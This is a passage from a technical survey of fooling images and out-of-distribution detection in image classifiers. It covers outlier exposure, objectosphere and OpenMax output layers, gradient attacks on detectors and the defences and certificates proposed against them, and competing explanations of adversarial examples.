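The improvement extended to noise, even though the extra training images were photographs. For noise in which every value is one of two extremes, the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC rose from 0.799 to 0.998.

When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as the rubbish, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. This agrees with what Hein and colleagues found on unfamiliar photographs, but not with the large improvement they found on house numbers. Hein and colleagues blurred their noise, which may have made it more useful for training than plain distortion.

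The variety of the rubbish images also mattered. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its rubbish was CIFAR-10, which has many images but only ten kinds of object. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved as its rubbish grew from 10 to 30 CIFAR-100 classes, but 50 classes were hardly better than 30. The number of images mattered less, and 50,000 tiny images worked almost as well as a much larger sample. Giving extra weight to the rubbish images that were hardest to tell from the real classes improved detection of the hardest unfamiliar inputs but made detection of noise slightly worse.

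The same idea partly repaired the generative models that assign higher probability to house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one, PixelCNN++, on CIFAR-10 and used its probabilities to detect house numbers. The AUROC was 0.158, far worse than guessing. It rose to 0.758 after further training that rewarded the model for ranking real CIFAR-10 images above outliers.

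A practical drawback of training on outliers is that they rarely come with a classifier's own training set. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that someone has to scrape, curate or download them.

More importantly, nobody had optimized the images in these tests against the classifier. CEDA also had a perfect record on ordinary noise, but a short search found images that fooled it. A good average on noise is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would resist SPOOF or evolved patterns. The results are also from 2018 and mostly concern small images. The 2025 retraining of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 used an extra class, so it doesn't test whether even-split training on varied photographs would have protected them.

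### An extra class or an even split?

An extra class requires the network to map all rubbish inputs, however different, to features in the region where that class scores highest. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, consider this restriction unnecessary because unfamiliar inputs already tend to produce short feature vectors. In a small digit network, the average length was 94.9 for real digits and 32.3 for characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi.

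They tested two ways to exploit this. The first, the entropic open-set loss, is the even-split penalty. The second, the objectosphere loss, adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector F:

- for a familiar image, max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)², which pushes its length above a chosen minimum ξ
- for rubbish, ‖F‖², which pushes its length towards zero

If the last layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero gives every label a logit of zero, so all labels get equal probability. In the digit network, this loss reduced the average length of the feature vectors to 2.2 for the Devanagari characters but left it at 76.8 for real digits.

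The digit network was trained with handwritten letters as rubbish images, and the CIFAR-10 network with half of the CIFAR-100 categories. The table shows how many familiar images each method still classified correctly with the threshold set to accept only 1% of the unfamiliar ones. The method in the last row multiplies the confidence by the length of the feature vector, which did not help on digits.

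| Method | Digits, tested on Devanagari | CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | CIFAR-10, tested on the other half of CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.8% | 46.0% | 23.4% |
| Extra class | 75.3% | 48.0% | 34.3% |
| Even split | 95.8% | 42.8% | 35.0% |
| Objectosphere | 96.6% | 50.7% | 36.0% |
| Objectosphere with scaling | Not given | 54.5% | 43.3% |

An even split did much better than an extra class on digits, about the same on CIFAR-100, and worse than ordinary training on SVHN. Dhamija and colleagues found that the extra class beat both new losses on CIFAR-10 when the threshold was very strict, unless the losses used the scaling. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive than those with an even split, even after Outlier Exposure. The even split therefore has the better record overall, but the ranking depends on the images.

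The even split also has a drawback that these tests do not measure. Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish ten breeds of dog and is given a blurred photograph that could show any of them. The correct output is about 10% for each breed, which is also the output it was trained to give for rubbish. A classifier with an extra class can instead give a low probability to "none of these" and spread the rest across the breeds.

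For both approaches, it matters which rubbish images are used. Dhamija and colleagues report that training a digit network on letters protected it against photographs, but training it on photographs did not protect it against letters. They compare this to the well-known value of hard negative examples, which are wrong answers that closely resemble right ones.

### Output layers that need no rubbish

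Some researchers have changed the output layer so that the network needs no rubbish images. The oldest such change adds a constant to the softmax fraction. Dhamija and colleagues trace it to a 1990 paper by Matan and colleagues on reading handwriting:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(α) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The constant α works like a fixed logit for an extra label. It lowers the confidence on images with weak evidence for every label. For example, a label with a logit of −13.9 and 999 rivals at −30 gets a confidence of 99.99% without the constant, but about one in a million if α is 0. But the constant does nothing against an image that produces a large logit, the kind that searches for fooling images are designed to find.

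Kardan and Stanley proposed the competitive overcomplete output layer in *Fitted Learning* (2016). It replaces each label's output with a group of units that compete through the softmax. During training, the units for the correct label must share the probability. When the network classifies a new image, it multiplies the outputs of the units in each group, so a label scores highly only if none of its units has a low output.

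Suppose each label has four units. On a familiar picture of a lion, the four lion units might each output 25%, which gives a product of about 0.0039. If one outputs 97% and the other three output 1% each, the total is the same but the product is about 4,000 times smaller. The layer uses the growth in logits that makes ReLU networks overconfident. Far from the training data, this growth tends to give one unit nearly all the probability, so the product shrinks towards zero. Fooling images are still possible, because a search could look for an image on which a label's four units share the probability evenly.

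Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed a layer called OpenMax specifically with fooling images in mind. It works with an already trained network and uses the activations that training images of each class produced to estimate how likely an image is to belong to no known class. They tested it on ImageNet photographs and thousands of fooling and unrelated images, and report that it clearly outperformed a threshold on softmax confidence and could reject fooling images.

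Those images came from attacks on ordinary classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) tested GoogLeNet with OpenMax against attacks aimed at OpenMax itself. When the attack only targeted a class, OpenMax resisted it better than softmax did. But OpenMax relies on the average activations of each class, and an attacker can optimize an image to imitate them. OpenMax was as vulnerable as softmax to unrecognizable images made this way.

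## Can a detector of unfamiliar inputs be fooled in the same way?

A search can raise a detector's score just as it raises a class score, so adding a detector to a classifier does not by itself stop fooling images. In tests on small photographs, common detectors scored unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones after researchers changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Training on images altered in this way helps a lot, but detection is still much less reliable when the changes are larger.

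### How detectors score an image

Many out-of-distribution detectors reuse a classifier that is already trained. They differ in which of its numbers they turn into S(x), the score that they compare with a threshold. The simplest, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016, uses the classifier's confidence:

S(x) = largest of p₁(x), …, p_K(x)

Fooling images get high confidence by definition, so this detector accepts them.

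ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in 2017, divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

S(x; T) = largest of exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

For a large T, this is roughly (1/K) × [1 + (z_max − z̄)/T], where z_max is the highest logit and z̄ is the average logit. Ordinary confidence flattens out near 100%, but this score keeps growing as the highest logit rises further above the average. Suppose a network has ten labels, with nine logits at 0 and the tenth at 10. Its ordinary confidence is 99.96%, and raising the tenth logit to 20 adds only 0.04 percentage points. With T = 1,000, the same change raises the score from 0.1009 to 0.1018, which doubles its excess over the 0.1 that ten equal logits would give.

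ODIN also moves the image slightly in the direction that raises its own score, then scores the result:

x̃ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Familiar images usually gain more from this step than unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between the two groups.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the logits without turning them into probabilities:

S(x) = log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

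Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on how high the logits are. With 1,000 labels, an image with a "lion" logit of −13.9 and all others at −30 gets the same 99.99% confidence as an image with a "lion" logit of 16.1 and all others at 0. Their energy scores are about −13.9 and 16.1, so a threshold of 0 would reject the first image, where the evidence is weak, and accept the second.

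Other detectors measure distance in feature space. Kimin Lee and three co-authors (2018) computed the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features typically vary around these averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

S(x) = −min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the image's feature vector, and Σ⁻¹ scales each difference by the usual spread. If one feature typically varies by 1 and an unrelated one by 10, a difference of 5 from the average adds 25 to the squared distance for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second. The full method combines the distances from several layers, with weights learned from familiar and unfamiliar examples.

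### Accepting the unfamiliar and rejecting the familiar

An optimizer can fool a detector by altering an unfamiliar image until the detector accepts it, or by altering a familiar image until the detector rejects it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, give the example of a system that recognizes traffic signs. If the detector accepts an altered mailbox, the classifier may label it a stop sign. If the detector rejects an altered stop sign, the system may not react to the sign.

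Both failures are possible because all of these scores are differentiable functions of the pixel values. Backpropagation can therefore compute how each pixel value affects the score, exactly as it does for a class. The usual attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows:

1. Start from the image, usually with a small random change.
2. Compute the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the image.
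3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount, in the direction that raises the score of an unfamiliar image or lowers the score of a familiar one.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to that limit.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps.

ODIN already takes one such step when it adjusts its input. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set the step size to 0.0014, about a third of a brightness level. An attacker can take more and larger steps in the same direction.

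The other scores are equally easy to fool. A search can raise the energy score by raising any one logit, and it can pass a distance-based detector by moving the image's features towards the average of some class, as in the attacks on OpenMax.

### How much damage do small changes do?

Chen and colleagues attacked several detectors by altering both the familiar and the unfamiliar test images in ten steps, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. The table shows the average AUROC over six collections of unfamiliar images.

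| Detector | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.719 | 0.024 |
| ODIN | 0.939 | 0.285 | 0.836 | 0.210 |
| Distance in feature space | 0.885 | 0.325 | 0.709 | 0.179 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

At an AUROC of 0.024, a detector ranks almost every pair of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the wrong order. Reversing the rule would not help, because the detector would then fail on unaltered images, and an attacker could search in the opposite direction.

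The damage was smaller for a network trained on German traffic signs, where the AUROC of the largest softmax value fell from 0.985 to 0.733 and that of Outlier Exposure fell from 0.999 to 0.961. But with a limit of 4/255, the two scores fell to 0.064 and 0.669.

In an earlier study, *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered only unfamiliar images. They used a CIFAR-10 network with ODIN and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Before the attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the unfamiliar images in every collection. They then changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 to raise the network's confidence in a randomly chosen label. ODIN missed 68.8% to 81.6% of the altered images from four collections of real pictures. With a limit of 16/255, it missed 97.4% to 99.8%.

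Altered noise images were harder to get past ODIN on this network. ODIN missed none of them at 8/255 and 4.2% at 16/255. On another network it missed nearly all of them, so its ability to detect them depended on the classifier.

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a classifier trained to spread its confidence evenly on synthetic unfamiliar images. The classifier missed at most 47.5% of the altered images, and its miss rate did not approach 100% even when the attack could change the images without limit. The researchers suspect that the classifier's gradients gave the search little useful information. If so, the detector may still be vulnerable to methods that do not use gradients, such as SPOOF and evolutionary search.

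These tests limit how much the pixels can change, which makes them easier for the detector than a search for fooling images would be. Sehwag and colleagues use a limit partly because an attacker may want to preserve a picture's content, such as a logo. An attacker who starts from noise has no content to preserve, and the researchers expect attacks on noise to succeed more often without a limit.

Attackers do not always need the network's weights. Sehwag and colleagues tested a commercial content-moderation service from Clarifai that returned only confidence scores. They took 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise, and estimated the gradients by querying the service repeatedly. They could alter every image to get each of four labels, such as "explicit" or "gore", with an average of 3,000 queries and an average confidence of 0.7.

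### The attack has to target the detector

A detector can look robust because researchers attacked the classifier's score instead of the detector's. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) found this problem with Open-Set Adversarial Defense (OSAD), which removes noise from a network's features and trains the network on altered familiar images. OSAD's developers had tested it with attacks on the classifier. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the classifier and the detector separately.

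| OSAD on CIFAR-10 | Attack on the classifier | Attack on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs labelled correctly | 41.9% | 77.7% |
| Detector's AUROC | 0.813 | 0.544 |

The attack on the classifier made it mislabel most of the photographs but had less effect on the detector. An altered photograph of a cat can get the label "dog" with high confidence, and a detector that relies on confidence will still accept it. Chen and colleagues consider it correct to accept the image, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a familiar class. The detectors they tested on CIFAR-10 rejected only 4% to 13% of such images.

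Sehwag and colleagues fooled the detector ODIN by raising the classifier's confidence in a label. This works on unfamiliar images because a confident label, whichever it is, makes the image look familiar to the detector. Making the detector reject a familiar image instead requires lowering the confidence, which is a different goal from changing the label. Tests that only try to change the labels of familiar images therefore provide little evidence about whether the detector can be made to accept unfamiliar images or reject familiar ones.

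### Training on altered images of both kinds

Chen and colleagues' defence, ALOE, is short for "adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure". It combines adversarial training with the even-split penalty H and minimizes

average of [max over δ of −log p_y(x + δ)] + λ × average of [max over δ of H(z + δ)]

Here x is a familiar image with correct label y, z is an unrelated photograph from the web, and no value in δ exceeds ε. At each step, the program looks for the change to x that makes the network least confident in y and the change to z that makes it most confident. ACET similarly trains on the images near noise that make the network most confident, but it does not alter the familiar images.

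On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 1/255, training on altered familiar images alone gave an AUROC of 0.667 under attack. Adding unaltered outliers raised it to 0.784, and altering the outliers too raised it to 0.913.

ALOE reduced the share of photographs labelled correctly only slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.1% to 93.9%, but on CIFAR-100 the share fell from 75.3% to 71.6%. ALOE also helped less on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC under attack was 0.612. When the limit on pixel changes rose to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, ALOE's AUROC fell to 0.755, still well above the 0.015 for Outlier Exposure without altered images.

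ATOM, a related method from some of the same researchers, selects training images from a collection of outliers. It aims to resist altered unfamiliar images, but not altered familiar ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested both methods with alterations limited to 8/255, along with a vision transformer that measures distance in feature space. The table shows the average AUROC over eight unfamiliar collections, for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

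| Detector | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with distance score | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE with softmax score | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The vision transformer was the best detector without an attack and the worst when the attack altered both kinds of image. ALOE's score without an attack was much lower than the 0.983 that Chen and colleagues had reported. This may be because Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it to resist changes of 8/255, but the two studies also used different test images.

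The last row is the paper's own method, Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD). It extracts features from images with a network that adversarial training has already made robust. A second network, the discriminator, learns to separate familiar features from unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar examples are photographs of food and varied fake features made by a generator. During training, the program alters the real images, both familiar and unfamiliar, to fool the discriminator. It leaves the generated features alone because the generator already makes them for that purpose.

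ATD depended on its robust features, and its AUROC with both kinds of image altered fell from 0.693 to 0.029 when the researchers extracted features with an ordinarily trained network instead. They attacked ATD with 100 steps, ten times as many as they used on the other detectors in the main comparison, so its advantage does not come from a weaker attack. It still ranked almost a third of the pairs incorrectly when both images were altered, compared with about 6% when neither was.

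An extra class can also work when the training includes altered outliers. Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network with a background class of only 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Attacks that altered ImageNet photographs to get a chosen label succeeded 7.4% of the time, down from 44.9%. Some of the protection carried over to datasets not used in training.

### What does a certificate guarantee?

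An attack shows only that a detector can do at least as badly as it does on the images the attack found, since a better search might find worse ones. A certificate is a proof that no image in a stated region can get a score above a stated value, which limits how badly the detector can do there.

One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a network has two labels and takes two input values, x₁ and x₂. Both are 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Each value then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Two ReLU units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), so each output lies between 0 and 0.2. If one label's score exceeds the other's by five times the sum of these outputs, its lead is at most 5 × 0.4 = 2 and its confidence is at most 88%. A detector that rejects inputs with confidence below 90% would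 therefore reject every input in this region.

The true maximum in this example is lower because the two units can't both have positive outputs, so the lead never exceeds 1 and the confidence never exceeds 73%. The range calculation gives a higher value because it treats the outputs as unrelated. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer, so a useful certificate usually requires training that keeps the calculated bounds small.

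This training can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Sehwag and colleagues tested networks trained with a different method for calculating such bounds. Their CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 labelled only 66.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, and the one trained for 8/255 labelled 27.1% correctly. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the same study scored between 80.1% and 95.2%, although their designs also differed.

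A certificate also doesn't cover images outside its region. The bounds in these networks covered the area around familiar images, so the researchers started their attacks from other images. On a digit network, when each pixel value could change by at most 0.1, an attack that started from digits produced the chosen label 0.6% of the time. The same attack succeeded 72.1% of the time when it started from ImageNet photographs. This did not violate the guarantee, because the guarantee did not apply to altered ImageNet photographs.

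A certified detector therefore needs bounds around unfamiliar images as well. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) covers such bounds. Chen and colleagues group it with *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) as work mainly about altered unfamiliar images. A low upper bound on the confidence around an unfamiliar image prevents the detector from accepting altered versions of that image, but it does not stop an attacker from making the detector reject a familiar one.

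Hein and colleagues' bound for RBF networks requires no list of unfamiliar images, but it covers only inputs far from the training data.

Certificates can also guarantee how well a detector ranks images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) works this out for the confidence of models that answer questions about pictures, where the aim is to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Suppose no attack can move any score by more than γ. Two scores that start more than 2γ apart then keep their order, even if one falls by γ and the other rises by γ. This gives

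AUROC under attack ≥ Pr(gap > 2γ) + ½ Pr(gap = 2γ)

where the gap is the score that should be higher minus the score that should be lower, before the attack.

The same argument applies to detectors. A detector that scores three familiar images 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 and two unfamiliar ones 0.97 and 0.40 ranks four of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.67. If an attack can move each score by up to 0.05, the familiar image is sure to stay ahead only in the three pairs where it leads by more than 0.1, and the guaranteed AUROC is 0.5. For the guarantee to be useful, a detector needs large gaps between familiar and unfamiliar scores as well as a small γ.

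The 2026 paper concludes that no measure of confidence meets this condition. It adds that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a measure can still rank answers better than chance overall even when an attack moves some scores further than the limit. A detector that fails to get a certificate may therefore still be useful under attack.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent defences work with a classifier that is already trained. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to an image 25 times and score each copy with an existing detector. They then calculate the median score, S_med, and the typical distance of the scores from that median, σ_med. Their detector, ROSS, rewards images whose scores are both high and stable:

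S(x) = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) × (1 + λ/σ_med)

S₉₅ is a threshold that 95% of familiar images exceed, and λ is usually 0.05. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and two images both have a median of 0.90. If σ_med is 0.01 for one and 0.10 for the other, their final scores are 1.90 and 1.00.

The amount of noise controls a trade-off. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 when an attack raises the scores of unfamiliar images.

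| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Limit of 2/255 | Limit of 4/255 | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

With the largest amount of noise, the attack has little effect, but the detector is poor even without an attack. Stoica and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 0.1 and applied ROSS to several existing scores. At 8/255, the best version reached 0.588 on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary softmax, energy and ODIN scores all fell below 0.06. On CIFAR-100, the best version reached only 0.447, which is worse than guessing.

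Most of these attacks targeted the score underneath ROSS, not ROSS itself. In one test on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 4/255, Stoica and colleagues attacked ROSS directly by averaging gradients over random noise. The AUROC was about 3 percentage points higher than under the simpler attack. They take this as a sign that the simpler attack is already strong, because averaged gradients are less precise when the added noise is small.

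An attacker who knows about ROSS can always use the simpler attack, so the strongest attack on ROSS must do at least as much damage. The weaker result therefore shows that this search worked poorly. ROSS also has no certificate, and a better search might find unfamiliar images with high, stable scores. The researchers say that adversarially trained defences may still be better against stronger attacks.

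In 2022, ATD scored higher than ROSS at the same limit, with an AUROC of 0.862 when only unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images were altered. The comparison is only rough, because the two studies used different networks and test collections and ATD needs special training. It suggests that changing the training still matters more than processing the scores afterwards.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses adversarial training. It criticizes earlier studies for reporting only one type of PGD attack, and averages its own results over five attacks and a test without any attack. Using more attacks makes it harder to miss a weakness, but an average can hide one attack that works very well. The worst result would better show how the detector would perform against someone who can choose the attack.

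Detectors built on CLIP and similar image-text models need no training on the familiar classes. As *NegRefine* (2025) describes, the user turns each class name into a caption, such as "This is a dog", and the model scores how well an image matches the captions. An image with a low score counts as unfamiliar. Some of these detectors also use captions for things outside the familiar classes, so the image has something else to match.

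*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that such detectors cope well with common image noise but are very sensitive to the wording of the captions. Resistance to ordinary noise is weak evidence that a detector will resist optimized images, as it was for the classifiers trained on random noise.

Freiberger and colleagues' optimized images are direct evidence that a search can raise the scores these detectors use. A detector that accepted any image with a high enough similarity to one class name would accept those images. Adding captions for unfamiliar things might make the attack harder, but the similarity scores for those captions are also differentiable, so a search could lower them while raising the class-name scores.

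## Do fooling images and small-perturbation adversarial examples have one cause?

The two problems probably share part of their cause. In both, a search coordinates many tiny effects on a logit so that they add up, and training does little to control the logits on images that don't occur in the data. But a classifier can resist small changes to photographs and still give confident labels to meaningless patterns, so a single cause can't fully explain both problems.

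### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed one explanation for both problems, which is that classifiers behave too much like linear functions. Suppose the lead of one label over another is a weighted sum of the input values, w · x. Adding a change η to the image adds w · η to the lead. If no value can change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

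w · η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

Here n is the number of input values and m is the average magnitude of a weight. The limit ε does not depend on the size of the image, but the sum has one term for every input value.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the average weight is 0.01 and each value changes by ε = 0.007, the step that fooled GoogLeNet, in the direction that favours a rival label. The rival then gains 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, on the correct label. If the correct label was ahead by 5, the rival is now ahead by 5.5. Counting only those two labels, the confidence goes from 99.3% in the right one to 99.6% in the wrong one. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the lead by only about 0.03.

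The same sum explains fooling images if the limit on ε is removed. A search that starts from noise doesn't have to preserve a picture, so it can take steps ten times as large and raise the class score ten times as much.

Some of the evidence fits this account well. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, mislabelled 99.9% of handwritten digits when each pixel value was changed by 0.25, and it also gave confident labels to most noise images. An RBF network, whose units respond only near stored points, resisted both problems. It mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

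The linear account also offers a reason why different classifiers make the same mistakes. If they all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce, their weights point in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep maxout network, then gave them to two simpler classifiers, softmax regression and an RBF network. When softmax regression and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same label 54.3% of the time.

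### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the formula accounts for the change in the lead but not for the lead itself. Both grow with the number of pixels, so their ratio stays the same.

They tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51, and training a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so higher resolution did not make the classifier easier to fool.

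The formula is still correct, but m shrinks as n grows. When 51 pixels replace one, each needs only about 1/51 of the weight to produce the same score, so εmn hardly changes. The shift of 10.5 in the example above therefore depends on the assumed weight of 0.01 as much as on the number of pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also built a classification problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier had weights near zero on the left half and equal weights on the right. Following the gradient from an image in the black class turns its right half grey and then white, so by the time the classifier changes its label, a person would too.

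This classifier would also be hard to fool with static. If its lead on real images is 10, its typical lead on an image of pure static is about 0.08, which gives a confidence of 52%. The valid image with the highest score has a completely white right half, so it really belongs to the class. Linearity alone therefore causes neither problem, because both also depend on the direction of the weights.

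Their own explanation is that a classifier's boundary can tilt in directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose each input has two values, x₁ and x₂. Every training image of a lion has x₁ = 1, every library has x₁ = −1, and x₂ is always 0. One classifier computes the score for "lion" minus the score for "library" as x₁, and another computes it as x₁ + 10x₂. Both label all the training images correctly.

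The second classifier labels a lion as a library if x₂ falls by 0.11. It also gives a lead of 10, and so a confidence of 99.995%, to the input (0, 1), which resembles neither class. The first classifier gives that input 50%. Tanay and Griffin developed the idea to explain small perturbations, but here the same useless weight on x₂ also produces a fooling input.

This can happen even when the data vary slightly along a direction. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images, so accuracy on ordinary test images would barely change. They found that a stronger penalty on large weights reduces the tilt.

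### How straight is the path of an attack?

Deep networks are only piecewise linear, so the formula is exact only if an image and its altered copy lie in the same linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this with an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one linear region into another.

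The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear regions. In one set of tests, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a line of the same length in a random direction, though the ratio was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the images. The gradient along the line to the adversarial image differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

These results rule out the simplest version of the linear account, so the formula poorly predicts how far a deep network's logits will move. But the gradient can still give a useful direction for changing the input, even when it mispredicts the size of the change in the logits. One step along the initial gradient made the maxout network mislabel 89.4% of the test digits.

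Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist small changes had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same distance. So the more linear networks were harder to fool, which seems to conflict with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Both can be true, because a nearly linear network can still be hard to fool if its slope is small.

The objection matters less for inputs at extreme distances, because a ReLU network stays in one linear region there. Fooling images with valid pixel values are a harder case because the search that produces them may cross many linear regions, as a small perturbation does.

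### Useful patterns that people can't see

Another explanation places the cause in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the label.

For a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if

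average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

and robust if it is still useful after the worst permitted change δ:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

Suppose a faint texture has an average value of 0.5 on lions and −0.5 on libraries, so its usefulness is 0.5. If an invisible change can move the value by 0.8, its usefulness falls to −0.3 in the worst case. The texture helps a classifier label ordinary photographs, but an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong label.

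To test whether such features exist, the researchers altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen target label. They stored the altered photograph with that label, so a picture that people would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

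| Training set | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, one fixed target label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most persuasive. If every dog becomes a "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will label new dogs as cats and be wrong. The network reached 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, and could have done so only by using the small alterations. The result with random labels is slightly less clear because the alterations may include some visible evidence for the target label, though Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis that found this effect to be small.

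Several research groups published responses in the journal Distill. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the findings.

If this account also covers fooling images, their patterns should contain real statistical evidence for the label, and other networks trained on the same photographs should respond to it. Tests by Nguyen and colleagues give this some support, because a second network often gave the evolved images the same label, especially if it had the same design as the first. A more direct test is to add a small step towards a label to images of pure noise, train a new network on the results and see whether it can label real photographs.

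However, the account can't explain the confidence by itself. Its definitions average over ordinary images, so they don't limit the value a feature takes on static. A texture that is weak evidence for a class in every photograph can be overwhelming evidence when it fills the whole image.

It also does not cover every small-perturbation adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not fool other networks, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. If that is right, small-perturbation adversarial examples have at least two causes.

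### Changes that a network ignores

A network can also fail by responding too little to changes in its input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a network too sensitive if its output changes when nothing relevant to the task has changed, and too invariant if its output stays the same when something relevant has changed. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations.

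They trace this partly to the standard training loss. A network can lower this loss by finding enough evidence to separate the labels, and after that, representing anything else about the object reduces the loss only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their evolved patterns.

Vision scientists call two physically different inputs metamers if a system processes them as equivalent. *MAME*, a method for finding metamers, uses the term for both people and models. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that people and models ignore different things.

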